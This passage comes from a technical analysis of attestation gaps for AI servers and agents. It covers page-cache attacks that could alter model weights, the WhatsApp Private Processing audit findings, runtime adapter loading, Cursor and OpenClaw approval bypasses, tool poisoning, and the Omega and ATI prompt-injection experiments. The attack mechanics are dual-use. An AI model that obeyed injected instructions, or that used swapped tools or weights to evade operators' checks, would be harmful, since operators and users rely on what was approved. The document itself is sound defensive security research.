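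Dirty Frag came a few days later. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* describes it as two combined flaws in the kernel's networking code, each of which allows writing to the page cache. It worked even on machines where the administrator had disabled the component behind Copy Fail. On 13 May, Openwall (2026) published the disclosure of Fragnesia, a separate bug in the same area of networking code that needed its own patch. It too allowed writes to the cached pages of read-only files and needed no precise timing.

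According to CERT/CC, these changes are hard to notice because the kernel doesn't mark the altered page as modified, so it never writes the page back and the file on disk stays correct. The attack therefore bypasses checks of the disk's contents, as well as dm-verity, which had already checked the block when it was read from disk. But a program that hashed the file again in the ordinary way would read the altered page from the cache and get a different digest, so CERT/CC's conclusion that the attack bypasses checksums and integrity checks is too broad.

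The published attack on Copy Fail changes a system program to gain administrator rights. Used on a model file, a four-byte write would change two 16-bit weights, and an attacker could repeat it. The effect on the model would depend on how the server reads its weights. If the server has already copied them to a GPU, changing the cached file doesn't affect the running model. But if the server restarts while the altered pages are still in the cache, it loads them without another check. Tinfoil's example configuration restarts the server's container whenever it stops, and restarting a container doesn't empty the kernel's cache. A server that runs on a CPU and maps the model file directly could be affected immediately, because it may compute from the cached pages themselves.

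An attacker must already be able to run code inside the virtual machine to use any of these flaws. A cloud host can't exploit them merely by controlling the disk, so Modelwrap still protects the weights from the host, as Tinfoil designed it to. CERT/CC also notes that Copy Fail doesn't let an attacker move from a virtual machine to its host or to a neighbouring machine. The likely attacker is a compromised inference server or another program in the same virtual machine, such as a tool that an agent uses to run code.

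Putting that program in a separate container isn't enough, because containers on one machine share a kernel and its page cache. GitLab's *Talos Linux has a local privilege escalation from untrusted workloads* (2026) describes how an unprivileged container could use Copy Fail to corrupt cached files and take over the whole machine. Talos is a minimal version of Linux for running containers. Sidero Labs, which develops Talos, argues in *Exploit Fail* that its default settings reduce the practical impact, and points out that the published attack script can't run there because Talos has no Python interpreter. But the company also confirms that the Talos kernel had the flaw and tells users to upgrade. The missing interpreter blocks that script, but an attacker who can start a container can include other software in it.

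Tinfoil's virtual machine also has a reduced kernel, which helps only if Tinfoil left out the vulnerable component. Attestation identifies the exact kernel, so a client can refuse to use one that is known to be vulnerable, but it doesn't detect flaws. An operator who suspects tampering can empty the cache by restarting the whole virtual machine rather than just the container. The kernel then has to check every block again.

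An attacker who gains administrator rights may be able to bypass the disk check without touching the cached pages. Launchpad's *CVE 2022-2503* records an earlier flaw that let an administrator replace a dm-verity disk with an equivalent but unchecked one until the next reboot. Kernel developers have fixed that flaw, but the kernel that performs the check still runs inside the machine the attacker has entered. An attacker who takes control of the kernel can switch off verification or change the weights after they are verified.

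## Settings loaded after the measurement: the audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Tinfoil's boot process compares its configuration file with a measured digest before using any settings. When auditors examined WhatsApp's Private Processing in February 2025, its virtual machines read some of their settings without such a check. Whoever controlled the host could use those settings to load unapproved code, and the attestation report would still match the approved values.

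Private Processing lets WhatsApp users send messages to an AI model on Meta's servers, for example to summarise an unread conversation. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta can't normally read them, but the model needs the plain text. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, revised October 2026), the design prevents both Meta and outsiders from reading the messages.

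### Confidential machines and a public log

At the time of the audit, three kinds of confidential virtual machine handled each request. The phone connected to an orchestrator, which passed the text to a second machine running the language model. A third machine checked the model's output. All three used SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel TDX. The two that ran models also had NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential-computing mode.

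When the AMD processor launches a virtual machine, it computes a digest of the firmware, the kernel, the kernel command line and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the expected digest of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before use. Meta also submits the digest of each approved image to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which adds it to an append-only log and signs the entry. The phone sends messages only if the attestation report is valid and Cloudflare has signed the digest in it.

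Cloudflare's signature means that Meta can't run an image without leaving a public record, which researchers can use to find and inspect the image. It doesn't certify that the software is safe. Meta keeps its model weights and system prompts private, so outsiders see only their digests in the log. Meta's stated rule is that any attempt to break the privacy guarantee must either make the system refuse the data or become publicly discoverable.

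Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for ways around this. Six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on the review within a single month. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they assumed that the attacker could be a Meta engineer with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity.

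### Environment variables from an unmeasured disk

An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Many only adjust the program's behaviour, such as how much it logs. Others change how Linux loads the program, and one of these makes Linux load an extra code library into it.

The host gave each virtual machine a disk containing configuration files, certificates and proofs from Cloudflare's log. The launch digest did not cover this disk. During startup, the machine copied certain files from the disk and used one of them to set the environment variables for one of its services. In finding 13, Hess and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled the host could add the library-loading variable to that file and put the library on the same disk. Linux would then run the attacker's code with administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

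Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives the example of injected code that sends every message to a secret server. The phone would not detect this, because the attestation report would still be valid. The machines with GPUs had the same fault, so an attacker could also have used it to change the model's weights, although the auditors describe only the theft of messages.

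Nobody has to alter a measured byte for this attack. The kernel, the startup scripts and the server program on disk all still match their digests, so the condition b(t_use) = b(t_check) holds for each of them. The trouble is that b left out something that determined which code ran. If P is the measured software and c is the input it reads from the unmeasured disk, attestation establishes

H(P) = h

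but the machine runs P with the input c. The client needs P to behave acceptably for every c that it accepts, and here some values of c added arbitrary code. Making P read-only would not have helped, because the attack doesn't write to P.

Meta could have measured c or restricted what P accepts. Tinfoil measures its configuration file, which can be the same on every machine that serves a given model. The disk in WhatsApp's system also contained the host's network address and the certificate of its particular processor, so the disk's digest would have differed between machines.

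Meta restricted the input instead. According to Hess and colleagues, the startup code now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. The settings remain unmeasured, but the code that checks them is part of the measured image. A client that approves the image therefore also approves the range of settings the code allows.

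Trail of Bits describes the same fix slightly differently, as a check on the characters and a check for dangerous variables. A list of forbidden variables would be weaker than a list of permitted ones, because it blocks only the variables its author thought of.

### Hardware tables that contain programs

When an operating system starts, it also gets a description of the computer's hardware from the ACPI tables. The firmware supplies these tables on a physical machine, and the hypervisor supplies them on a virtual one. The tables can contain small programs for setting up devices. The kernel runs these programs, which can read and write memory.

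SEV-SNP prevents the hypervisor from directly reading or changing the virtual machine's memory. But the kernel inside the machine can do both, and finding 17 was that the kernel would run any program the hypervisor put in the tables. Hess and colleagues tested this with a table describing a device that didn't exist. They chose a value and a memory address, and the kernel wrote the value to that address during boot.

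They used a harmless value, but Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could use the same access to take messages or encryption keys from memory. The launch digest would not change, because the hypervisor delivers the tables separately from the initial memory contents that the processor measures.

As with the environment variables, approved software accepted an unmeasured input that decided what ran. This time the input was itself a program that could change measured code in memory. A layer below the kernel could block those changes by keeping the code read-only, but the program could still read messages and keys.

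Meta fixed this flaw by measuring the tables, which is practical because machines with the same virtual hardware can use the same ones. It adopted a bootloader based on Stage0, part of Google's open-source Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected digest of the tables, and the bootloader compares the tables it receives with that value. If a host changes only the tables, the comparison fails. If it also changes the expected digest, the launch digest no longer matches the one that Cloudflare signed. Trail of Bits writes that any tampering with the tables will change the attestation measurement, but the measurement changes only if the host also changes the expected digest.

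The bootloader also has to give the kernel the same copy of the tables that it compared, without fetching them from the hypervisor again.

### Mistakes in checking the model files

Three findings with lower ratings concern the model files. In finding 23, the virtual machine checked its private files, which include the weights and prompts, against the proofs from Cloudflare's log. When Hess and colleagues changed a file so that its digest no longer matched, the check reported an error, but the main server started anyway. The startup configuration ran the check before the server but did not require the check to succeed. Meta added that requirement, and in a new test the server did not start.

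Tests like this, which deliberately give a system bad input, would have caught many of the 28 issues, according to Trail of Bits.

Finding 19 concerns the way Meta computed the digest of a folder. Its software hashed each file, put the results in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed them together:

D = H(H(f₁) ‖ H(f₂) ‖ …)

The calculation of D does not include file names. Suppose a folder contains one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. Someone renames the long-conversation prompt to "ignored" and gives its old name to the short-conversation prompt. The alphabetical order of the contents stays the same, so D does not change, but the server now uses the wrong prompt for long conversations. Renaming files could also make a server load a different weight file from the one reviewers expected. Li and colleagues avoid this by checking each file's digest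 under its approved name.

The audit report's opening summary lists this issue as resolved, but its detailed review of Meta's fixes lists it as unresolved. Meta responded that private files contain no code that the virtual machine would run, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. The first point addresses the risk of unapproved code, but a server can load the wrong prompt or weights without running any unapproved code.

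When the auditors first looked, some private files could contain code. The servers loaded weights from pickle files, a Python format that can run a program when opened (Finding 15). Reviewers who approved the digest of such a file could have missed a program hidden in it. Meta moved to the vLLM inference server, which Hess and colleagues say does not load models from pickle files. Meta's white paper specifies safetensors, a format that stores weights without code.

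### Old reports and false firmware versions

Findings 7 and 8 were also high-severity but did not involve unmeasured settings. In finding 7, the attestation report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into a virtual machine once could save its report and private key, then use them indefinitely to impersonate the service from an ordinary computer. Meta added a nonce, which the phone sends when it opens the connection.

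In finding 8, the phone relied on the security patch level that the firmware reported for itself. An attacker who controlled old firmware could make it report an up-to-date level. AMD also puts the patch level in the certificate for the key that signs the report, where the firmware can't change it. WhatsApp now checks that value and requires a minimum.

By the end of the review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all eight of low or informational severity. Two of the partly resolved issues were rated high severity. One was that the phone accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, including those whose keys someone had physically extracted. The other was that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine images from source code, so they had to look for malicious changes in the finished binaries.

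### Packages that arrive after boot

Meta has since separated the application from the base operating system so that it can update them independently. The application arrives after the launch measurement, through a folder shared with the host. The package loader, a program in the measured file system, copies the application, hashes it, verifies the digest and then starts it. If the loader hashes and starts its own copy, the host can't swap the application between those two steps.

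The white paper is less clear about where the loader gets the expected digest. Meta first describes a list of packages and digests in the measured file system, then says the host supplies the list along with the package. A measured list limits the loader to the versions on it. If the list comes from the host, only the proof from Cloudflare's log restricts what the loader accepts, and the host can choose any logged version that has not expired or been revoked. For models, that could include versions several months old, because Meta sets their expiry "on the order of months".

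The virtual machine loads the application only once, at boot, and has to restart to load another version. Meta says this avoids time-of-check-to-time-of-use concerns when attesting the workload. Loading once does remove the later read from the host that made the path loader unsafe, but it doesn't prevent software inside the virtual machine from changing the application in memory.

The host can also send some data while the service is running, through a channel kept open for files that need regular updates, such as the list of revoked software. Programs inside the virtual machine validate each file before copying it into memory. Meta's list of threats includes unmeasured configurations and changes to files while the machine loads them from the host.

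### Servers that load new weights on command

An inference server may have a command for loading other weights while it runs. If the approved program includes that command, anyone who can use it can change the weights without tampering with anything.

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes such a command for adapters like the one that Li and colleagues loaded. An operator switches it on with an environment variable. The server then accepts a web request that gives an adapter's name and location, and loads the adapter without restarting. Another option replaces a loaded adapter with a new version under the same name. It exists for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the weights change continually while the server produces answers. A customer who asks for the same adapter twice could therefore get answers from different weights.

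SGLang, another open-source inference server, can replace the base model too. According to its documentation, it can load new weights from disk without a restart if the new model has the same architecture and number of parameters. It can also take weights directly from memory or from other machines in a training system. The request can include an optional version label, but the sender chooses the text, so it doesn't prove which weights the server loaded.

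None of these commands changes the launch measurement, because the program that carries them out stays the same. A read-only disk for the approved model doesn't help either if a command can point the program to another location.

Read-only memory would stop the server from overwriting the base weights, but it would not stop it from adding an adapter. For a layer with base weights W, a server with an adapter computes with

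W + s·BA

where B and A are the adapter's two small matrices and s is its scaling setting. The server can put B and A in new memory, so every byte of W remains as approved while the answers change. With enough free memory, it could also load a whole second model and use that one instead. Protecting the approved weights is therefore not enough unless the protection also covers the code and settings that decide which weights the server uses.

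An access key can limit who gives these commands, but servers don't always require one by default. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* states that the administrative commands, including those that replace weights, need no authentication unless the operator sets a key. With vLLM, the operator can require a key for addresses that begin with /v1, including the one for loading adapters, but vLLM's developers warn that many other sensitive addresses on the same server remain open. A key doesn't stop an operator who holds it, and that operator may be the person the client wants to check.

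A fixed interface removes the commands altogether. The operator can build the server without them, as Li and colleagues did for their adapter's scaling setting, or add a small program to the measured image that forwards only requests for answers. If the commands remain in the code, the client needs evidence that they are switched off, so the measurement has to cover the relevant settings as well as the program.

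Finding 13 is relevant here because vLLM controls adapter loading through an environment variable. Setting it to "True" turns loading on, and that value would pass any check for unusual characters. A list of variables that can inject code might not include this one, but a list of permitted variables would block it unless the operator had deliberately allowed it.

Some services need to offer many adapters and can't remove the command. They can put the digests of the permitted adapters in the measured configuration and check each adapter as they load it:

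```
data = read(requested_adapter)
if H(data) not in measured_digests: refuse
load_from_memory(data)
```

As before, the server has to build the adapter from the bytes it hashed. The list also has to identify adapters by their contents rather than their names. vLLM has an optional plug-in that downloads adapters from a list of permitted Hugging Face repositories, but a repository's owner can change its files. vLLM's developers say that remote downloads are insecure and not meant for production. The distinction between contents and names also applies to tools and prompts that an agent fetches after approval.

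From a measured list, the client can learn which adapters the server could load, but not which one it used for a particular answer. On Intel TDX, the server could add each adapter's digest to one of the extendable registers, so that later reports would cover every adapter loaded since boot.

With either method, a client approving the service can't know which weights a continually trained model will use, because those weights don't exist yet. The server can restrict updates to those signed with a particular key, but the client then has to trust whoever holds that key to choose the weights.

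## Agent tools and instructions changed after approval

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that search files, run commands or send messages. In 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked users to approve each tool configuration once. After that it checked only the configuration's name, so it ran any command that somebody later put under that name. An adapter approved by name has the same weakness, but a changed tool can run commands on the user's computer immediately.

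### What identifies an agent

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for AI agents, distinguishes a model from an agent built on it. A hash of the weights can identify the model, and the hash stays the same until someone retrains the model. An agent also has a system prompt, tool permissions and credentials, all of which can change while the weights stay the same.

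To identify the whole agent, an operator can hash each part and then hash the list of results:

A = H((n₁, H(x₁)), (n₂, H(x₂)), …, (n_k, H(x_k)))

Here xᵢ is the content of a part and nᵢ is its name. The list has to include the names because otherwise someone could swap two approved prompts without changing A, as in WhatsApp's folder digest. It should also include start-up settings, such as the environment variables that let a host add code to WhatsApp's servers.

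Some parts of an agent are easier to hash than others:

| Part | Where it comes from | What a digest can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program, interpreter and libraries | Files installed before the start | The files, but not code that the interpreter receives later |
| Model and adapters | Files, or a service that another company hosts | Weight files; for a hosted model, only its name and address |
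| System prompt | A file or setting, to which the program may add the date or user details | The fixed part |
| Tool definitions | A local file, or a tool server that the agent contacts while running | The copy that the agent received |
| Remote services | Computers that other people run | The address and definition, but not the program behind them |
| Memory, conversation and generated code | The agent's own work | Nothing in advance, because they change by design |

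An operator can put the files on a measured read-only disk, as Tinfoil does with weights. This also protects local tool definitions if the agent has no other source of definitions, but it can't protect definitions that the agent later fetches from a server.

### Cursor's approval by name

Cursor connects its agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. A project can include a configuration file with an entry for each tool server, which contains the server's name and the command and arguments that start it on the user's computer. Teams often keep this file in the project's shared repository, so one person's edit reaches everyone who synchronises their copy.

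Cursor asked for approval when a user opened a project with a new entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136*, a disclosure by the security company Check Point, that the approval applied to the entry's name. They had a harmless command approved and then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the computer. Cursor ran the replacement every time the user opened the project, without asking for approval again.

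Cursor checked only an entry's name before running its command. Unlike the path loader of Li and colleagues, it never compared the content with an approved version. An attacker could therefore change the command weeks after approval and didn't need to act in the short interval between check and use.

The vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needs write access to a repository branch that the victim uses, or a way to write files on the victim's computer. An attacker with repository access could also put malicious code in the project itself, but a colleague would have to run it, whereas Cursor ran the changed command as soon as the colleague opened the project. An assessment in the record, dated 4 August 2025, lists no known exploitation.

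Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the problem, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now makes Cursor ask for approval again. The user still has to read the new command before accepting it.

Names can also mislead someone who investigates afterwards. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a design from the software company JFrog, proposes a signed record of the agent sessions behind each change to a program. The record's list of tools requires each tool's name and allows a version, but has no field for a digest. If somebody replaced a tool but kept its name and version, its entry in that list would stay the same.

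### Approved commands that run changed scripts

Comparing the full command doesn't catch changes to a script it runs, because someone can rewrite the script without changing the command. Charikov and colleagues describe tests only with changed entries, so their result doesn't show whether Cursor 1.3 would detect a changed script.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can ask for approval before it runs a command, had this flaw in March 2026. According to GitLab's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a caller could get approval for a command that runs a script and then rewrite the script before OpenClaw ran it. The command and its arguments still matched the approved ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, lists versions before 2026.3.8 as affected and rates the severity as medium.

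An advisory published a day later describes the same weakness for script runners that OpenClaw did not recognise. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) names two of them, tsx and jiti, and OSV (2026) gives 2026.3.11 as the fixed version. A program that needs special handling for each script runner will probably miss some. It would be safer to refuse approval whenever the program can't determine which files a command will execute.

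OpenClaw also had a flaw in how it compared commands. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes an approval check that removed spaces from the ends of the command's parts, while the code that ran the command kept them. A program name with a space at the end could therefore start a different program from the one the approver saw. An approval check can safely ignore a difference only if the code that runs the command ignores it too, so Cursor has reason to prompt again after an added space.

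### Interpreted and generated code

Measuring files at program start can miss a changed script. When a user starts a Python script by passing its name to Python, the operating system executes the Python interpreter, which then opens the script as ordinary data. A rule that hashes only executed programs records the interpreter's hash, which is the same whatever the script contains.

The operator can extend the rule to every file the interpreter opens. But an agent's interpreter also opens documents, web downloads and its own notes, so the log would fill with digests that nobody had approved. The operator would have to separate code from data, but the interpreter can treat the same file as either.

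An agent can run code that is never saved as a file. For example, a model may write a short program to analyse a spreadsheet, and the agent may pass the text directly to Python. If the model wrote the program after the approval, nobody could have approved its digest. Making the interpreter read-only doesn't prevent this, because the interpreter can run new code without changing itself.

An operator who wants an agent to write code therefore has to limit what that code can do. The agent can run the code in a sandbox without access to the agent's own program and settings, and a separate program can check each tool call against a policy. The approved digests then cover the interpreter, the sandbox and the policy.

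### Remote tools

A remote tool runs on its provider's computer, but the agent can hash the definition it receives, which typically contains the tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Hashing it is useful because the model reads the description, and an attacker can hide instructions there. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

The tool's answer, however, depends on more than its definition. If the provider runs program R with data d, a request q produces the answer

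a = R(q, d)

The definition's digest covers neither R nor d, so the provider can replace R without changing the definition. The agent will still find the expected digest before every call.

The provider could run R in a TEE and send the agent an attestation report tied to the connection that carries the requests. The agent could then check which program had started. It still couldn't fix d in advance, and fixing d would defeat the purpose of a search tool or a price service, because users want current data. An agent has to treat the answer as untrusted input even if it has verified the tool's program.

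### A tool definition that changes at 09:05

Suppose a company approves an agent at 09:00. One of the agent's tools, send_report, has a definition T₀ that sends reports to the company's server. At 09:05, someone with access to the definition file replaces T₀ with T₁, which keeps the tool's name but sends reports to an outside server. The agent uses the tool at 09:02 and 09:06, and the company restarts the agent at 09:20.

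| Form of approval | Call at 09:02 | Call at 09:06 | After the restart at 09:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, file read for each call | Uses T₀ | Uses T₁ | Uses T₁ |
| By digest at start-up, checked copy kept in memory | Uses T₀ | Uses T₀ | Agent refuses to start |
| By digest at start-up, file read again for each call | Uses T₀ | Uses T₁ | Agent refuses to start |
| By digest at every call | Uses T₀ | Refuses the call | Refuses the call |

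With approval by name, the report goes to the outside server at 09:06, and nothing stops later reports from going there too.

The effect of a digest check at start-up depends on whether the agent reads the file again afterwards. If the agent keeps the copy it hashed, it continues to use T₀, like the in-memory loader. If it reopens the file for each call, it uses T₁ for fifteen minutes, until the restart, even though it passed the check at 09:00. A log that recorded only the start-up check would look the same in both cases.

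A check at every call prevents the change from taking effect, provided the agent uses the copy that it hashed:

```
data = read(tool_file)
if H(data) != approved_digest: refuse and ask for approval
call_tool(parse(data), arguments)
```

The approved digest must also be stored where the attacker cannot change it. In a shared repository, someone who can edit the definition can probably also edit a digest stored next to it.

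Tool definitions are small, so hashing one for each call takes very little time. Hashing 140 GB of weights before every answer would be impractical, which is one reason designers treat the parts of an agent differently.

None of the four methods detects a change to the program on the company's server if T₀ stays the same. The agent would send the reports to the approved address, and the new program could forward them elsewhere.

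### Omega

According to Otsuka and colleagues, current authentication verifies an agent's credential, such as a token or certificate, but not the weights and system prompt behind it. Omega, an earlier research system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), measures several of the parts behind the credential. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP and runs the models on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential-computing mode.

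Omega measures the agent in layers. The processor first measures a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor contains a software version of a TPM, which records digests of the firmware and the rest of Omega's software as they load. Booting continues only if the digests match reference values inside the monitor.

The user then sends a nonce and receives an attestation report signed by the processor. The report includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report and a hash of a public key. The user and Omega use that key to set up an encrypted connection, which ties later requests to the machine the user just checked.

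When a user first calls an agent application, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry. It hashes each one and stores the digests in protected memory. For later requests, it reuses those digests and hashes only the user's input, the user's policy and the result. Omega sends the user all these digests and a new nonce with the answer.

Bodea and colleagues measured attestation times of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent, and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output together. A later request that reuses the first three attestations can therefore avoid about 25.5 of the 25.7 seconds.

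A stored digest remains accurate only if the component hasn't changed since its first use. To prevent such changes, Omega relies on a feature of SEV-SNP that divides the virtual machine into privilege levels. The monitor runs at the highest level, Omega's main software at the next, and the agents and models below that, where they can't write to the levels above. Omega's page tables separate the agents from one another.

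The prototype did not include the privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues also tested it without the trusted boot. They estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the response time. That estimate concerns only speed, so the experiments give no evidence about whether the isolation would keep a measured component unchanged. The threat model also excludes attacks that compromise a component after Omega has validated it, so it does not cover the time between check and use for an agent that runs for days.

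Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that an accepted report belongs to a result from a genuine Omega machine with the requested configuration. The proof assumes that attestation works on the processor and GPU and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers the messages between the parties and doesn't address whether software could alter the agent's memory.

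The treatment of tools is less complete. Bodea and colleagues list "tool attestation" as the defence against tool poisoning and do not test that attack because they consider it prevented by design. But their description of the protocol includes no step that measures an external tool, and external services are outside the trusted computing base. Omega's policies can restrict which server an agent contacts, which function it calls and which arguments it passes. In the 09:05 example, a policy that permits only the company's server would block T₁. It would not detect a new tool description from the permitted server, because the server and function name would stay the same.

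Policies can restrict actions that nobody could have approved in advance. Bodea and colleagues tested such policies by putting malicious instructions into the context of an agent with simulated tools. Across five kinds of attack, with 20 prompts each and ten runs, the instructions succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without a policy and in none with one. In one kind of attack, the instructions raised the amount of a money transfer, and the policy's success depended on the user refusing to confirm the altered transfer.

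The policy only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With the model GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions, 71.2% with malicious instructions in its context, and 81% with both malicious instructions and an active policy. Checking a call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds.

An agent's long-term memory can't have a fixed digest because the agent keeps adding to it. Omega instead encrypts each new entry with an integrity check and adds a value from a trusted counter, so the storage operator can't alter an entry or restore an older copy unnoticed.

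### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents that send each other requests across organisations. The system checks certificates to establish who sent a request. Before the receiving agent's model runs, the system compares that agent's model, one selected tool and the hash of its system prompt with the approved values.

Nguyen and Husain tested the system in a simulation of eight organisations, run in a single process on one computer. The system made the comparison once, when a request entered the simulated network, and did not check agents that the request reached later. The program made the comparisons itself, without signed reports. They argue that a signature would add nothing there, because no untrusted party produced the measurements. That is reasonable for the simulation, but it means the experiment can't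 show how the system would handle a false report from another organisation.

They planned 75 trials of each attack, testing five wordings on each of five agent models three times. A panel of five language models judged whether the attack had been stopped.

| Change to the agent | Stopped before the comparison was added | Stopped with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned search tool | 81% | 100% |
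| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The 100% results are expected, since the program refuses any value other than the approved one. The first column is more informative about the agents. The substitute model did its job normally, so nobody could have noticed the swap from its refusals. The altered-prompt attack failed only when the model declined to follow the prompt.

The comparison identified the tool by its module and function names and did not hash its code. It caught the replacement in the experiment, but an edit made inside the function would leave both names unchanged and would probably go undetected. Cursor's approval had a similar weakness. The model check did not hash weights either, and could not have for GPT-4o-mini, one of the agents tested, because OpenAI does not release that model's weights.

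A hash of the system prompt also does not cover instructions that arrive with the data. When Nguyen and Husain hid an instruction in notes that the agent read, 52% of attacks were stopped both before and after they added the comparison. They call this a separate problem that their checks do not address.

Checking tools at each request is more frequent than checking them at start-up, but one request can involve many tool calls. If a tool is checked at 09:04, when the request enters, and changes at 09:05, the agent's call at 09:06 uses the changed tool without another check. The system also applies rules to each database read and write, for example to stop one organisation from changing another's records, but those rules don't compare the tool with its approved version.

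The two designs differ in what they check and in how much of it their experiments covered:

| | Omega | Agent Trust Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the check | At a component's first use; later requests reuse the digest | Once, when a request enters |
| Model | Digest | Comparison with the approved model, without hashing weights |
| Tools | Policy on servers, functions and arguments; no described step for measuring external tools | Module and function name of one tool |
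| Evidence for the user | Processor-signed platform report and digests with each result | No signed reports in the tests |
| Experiments | Prototype without privilege levels or trusted boot | Simulation in one process |

Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that lets the calling agent's host send a signed report of the agent's model, tools and prompt with each request. The receiving organisation compares the report with the approved values. They credit this check of the caller with stopping the three attacks, but their results come from the simulation, which checked the receiving agent instead.

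The host makes the package's reports, so an attacker who controls the host could run a changed prompt and sign a report with the approved hash. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and suggest hardware-backed attestation, which they have not built. A TEE could prevent the host from writing the report, but the measured program inside would still have to hash the prompt and tools that the agent uses for each request.

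## Programs changed in memory after measurement: the TPM and Linux IMA

Someone with enough privilege on a server can change a program after it has started without altering any approved file or setting. An attestation report containing the program's load-time digest will look the same as before. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues demonstrated this on PCs with TPMs in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008) and proposed a way to connect the TPM to the computer's memory. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) has a related gap, because it hashes a file once and the kernel may later reread the file from disk.

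### What a TPM register describes

Besides signing its register values, a TPM can "seal" a key to particular values, so that it uses the key only while the registers hold them. Either way, the TPM relies on a value that other software computed earlier. If c(t) is a program's code at time t, the register contains

r = H(r_old ‖ H(c(t_measured)))

and the TPM compares r with the value that the key's owner chose. The code at the moment the TPM uses the key, c(t_release), appears nowhere in the calculation.

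For their demonstration, Bratus and colleagues wrote a small login program. After the machine had loaded and measured it, they changed one byte of the password check in memory, which reversed a decision in the code. The program then accepted any wrong password, while the TPM's registers still held the approved values. Removing their attack software restored the original byte, so a later measurement would have found nothing wrong either.

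The attack needed a flaw in the kernel that let the attacker edit page tables, which record where each program's memory is and whether the program may write to it. Such an attacker could do plenty of harm without fooling a TPM, but an owner who seals a key relies on the TPM to withhold it from altered software. In their slides, Bratus and colleagues give the example of a certificate authority whose signing key is sealed to approved software. An attacker who changes that software in memory could have the TPM use the key without extracting it. On an AI server, an attacker could similarly disable the check on an agent's tool calls by changing one decision in the program that performs it.

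### Trapping writes to measured memory

Bratus and colleagues wanted the processor to detect such changes as they happen. Their proposal modifies the memory management unit (MMU), the part of the processor that translates memory addresses and enforces write permissions. It would work in four steps:

1. The programmer marks the code and data that should stay constant, for example in a special section of the program file.
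2. Once the program has finished setting up these regions, it seals them, and the MMU marks the memory as protected.
3. If any software tries to write to a sealed region, or to map the same physical memory somewhere else, the MMU interrupts it and starts a handler.
4. The handler compares the attempt with the programmer's policy. It can refuse the write or update a TPM register.

Bratus and colleagues considered two ways of updating the register. A "dynamic TPM" would hash the region again after every change, so that the register always matched the current contents. A "tamper-indicating TPM" would extend the register with a random number at the first change and then stop monitoring. Only a reboot could restore the register's approved value, so until then the TPM would not use the sealed key and the machine would fail attestation. They chose the second method because it has less overhead,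 although it shows the verifier only that something changed, not what changed.

Refusing the write protects more than updating the register because it keeps the program running the bytes that were checked. If the handler only updates the register, the altered program can continue, and the TPM can't take back a secret it has already released. For example, a model server that unsealed the key for its weights at start-up would still have the decrypted weights.

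Bratus and colleagues suggest the same treatment for any data that stays constant after a known point in a program, which would include the weights of a fixed model, but their prototype protected only code.

### The Xen prototype

Bratus and colleagues couldn't easily modify a processor, so they used the Xen hypervisor to imitate the new hardware. They ran the test system in a virtual machine with a software TPM.

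Linux already marks a program's code as read-only, so an ordinary write to it fails. An attacker has to change a page table first, and on their Xen system every such change passed through the hypervisor. When a protected program started, the kernel in the virtual machine sent Xen a list of the memory pages that held its code. Xen then looked for three kinds of change:

- an entry for the protected code that now pointed to different memory
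- an entry for the protected code that became writable
- a writable entry in any program that pointed to the protected memory

The third check was needed because the attacker can reach the victim's memory through another program's page tables, without touching the victim's own. Bratus and colleagues tried one attack of each kind. The prototype detected all three and then extended the software TPM's register with a random value. The researchers call the overhead "almost negligible", although the kernel had to load all of a program's code into memory at the start, which slowed the program's launch.

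The prototype did not cover direct memory access, in which a device writes to memory without going through the page tables, or code that the system moves to disk and reads back. It also could not stop attacks that leave the code intact, such as input that makes a program run its existing instructions in an unintended order, or malicious commands that one program passes to another. Malicious instructions in an agent's context are attacks of this kind.

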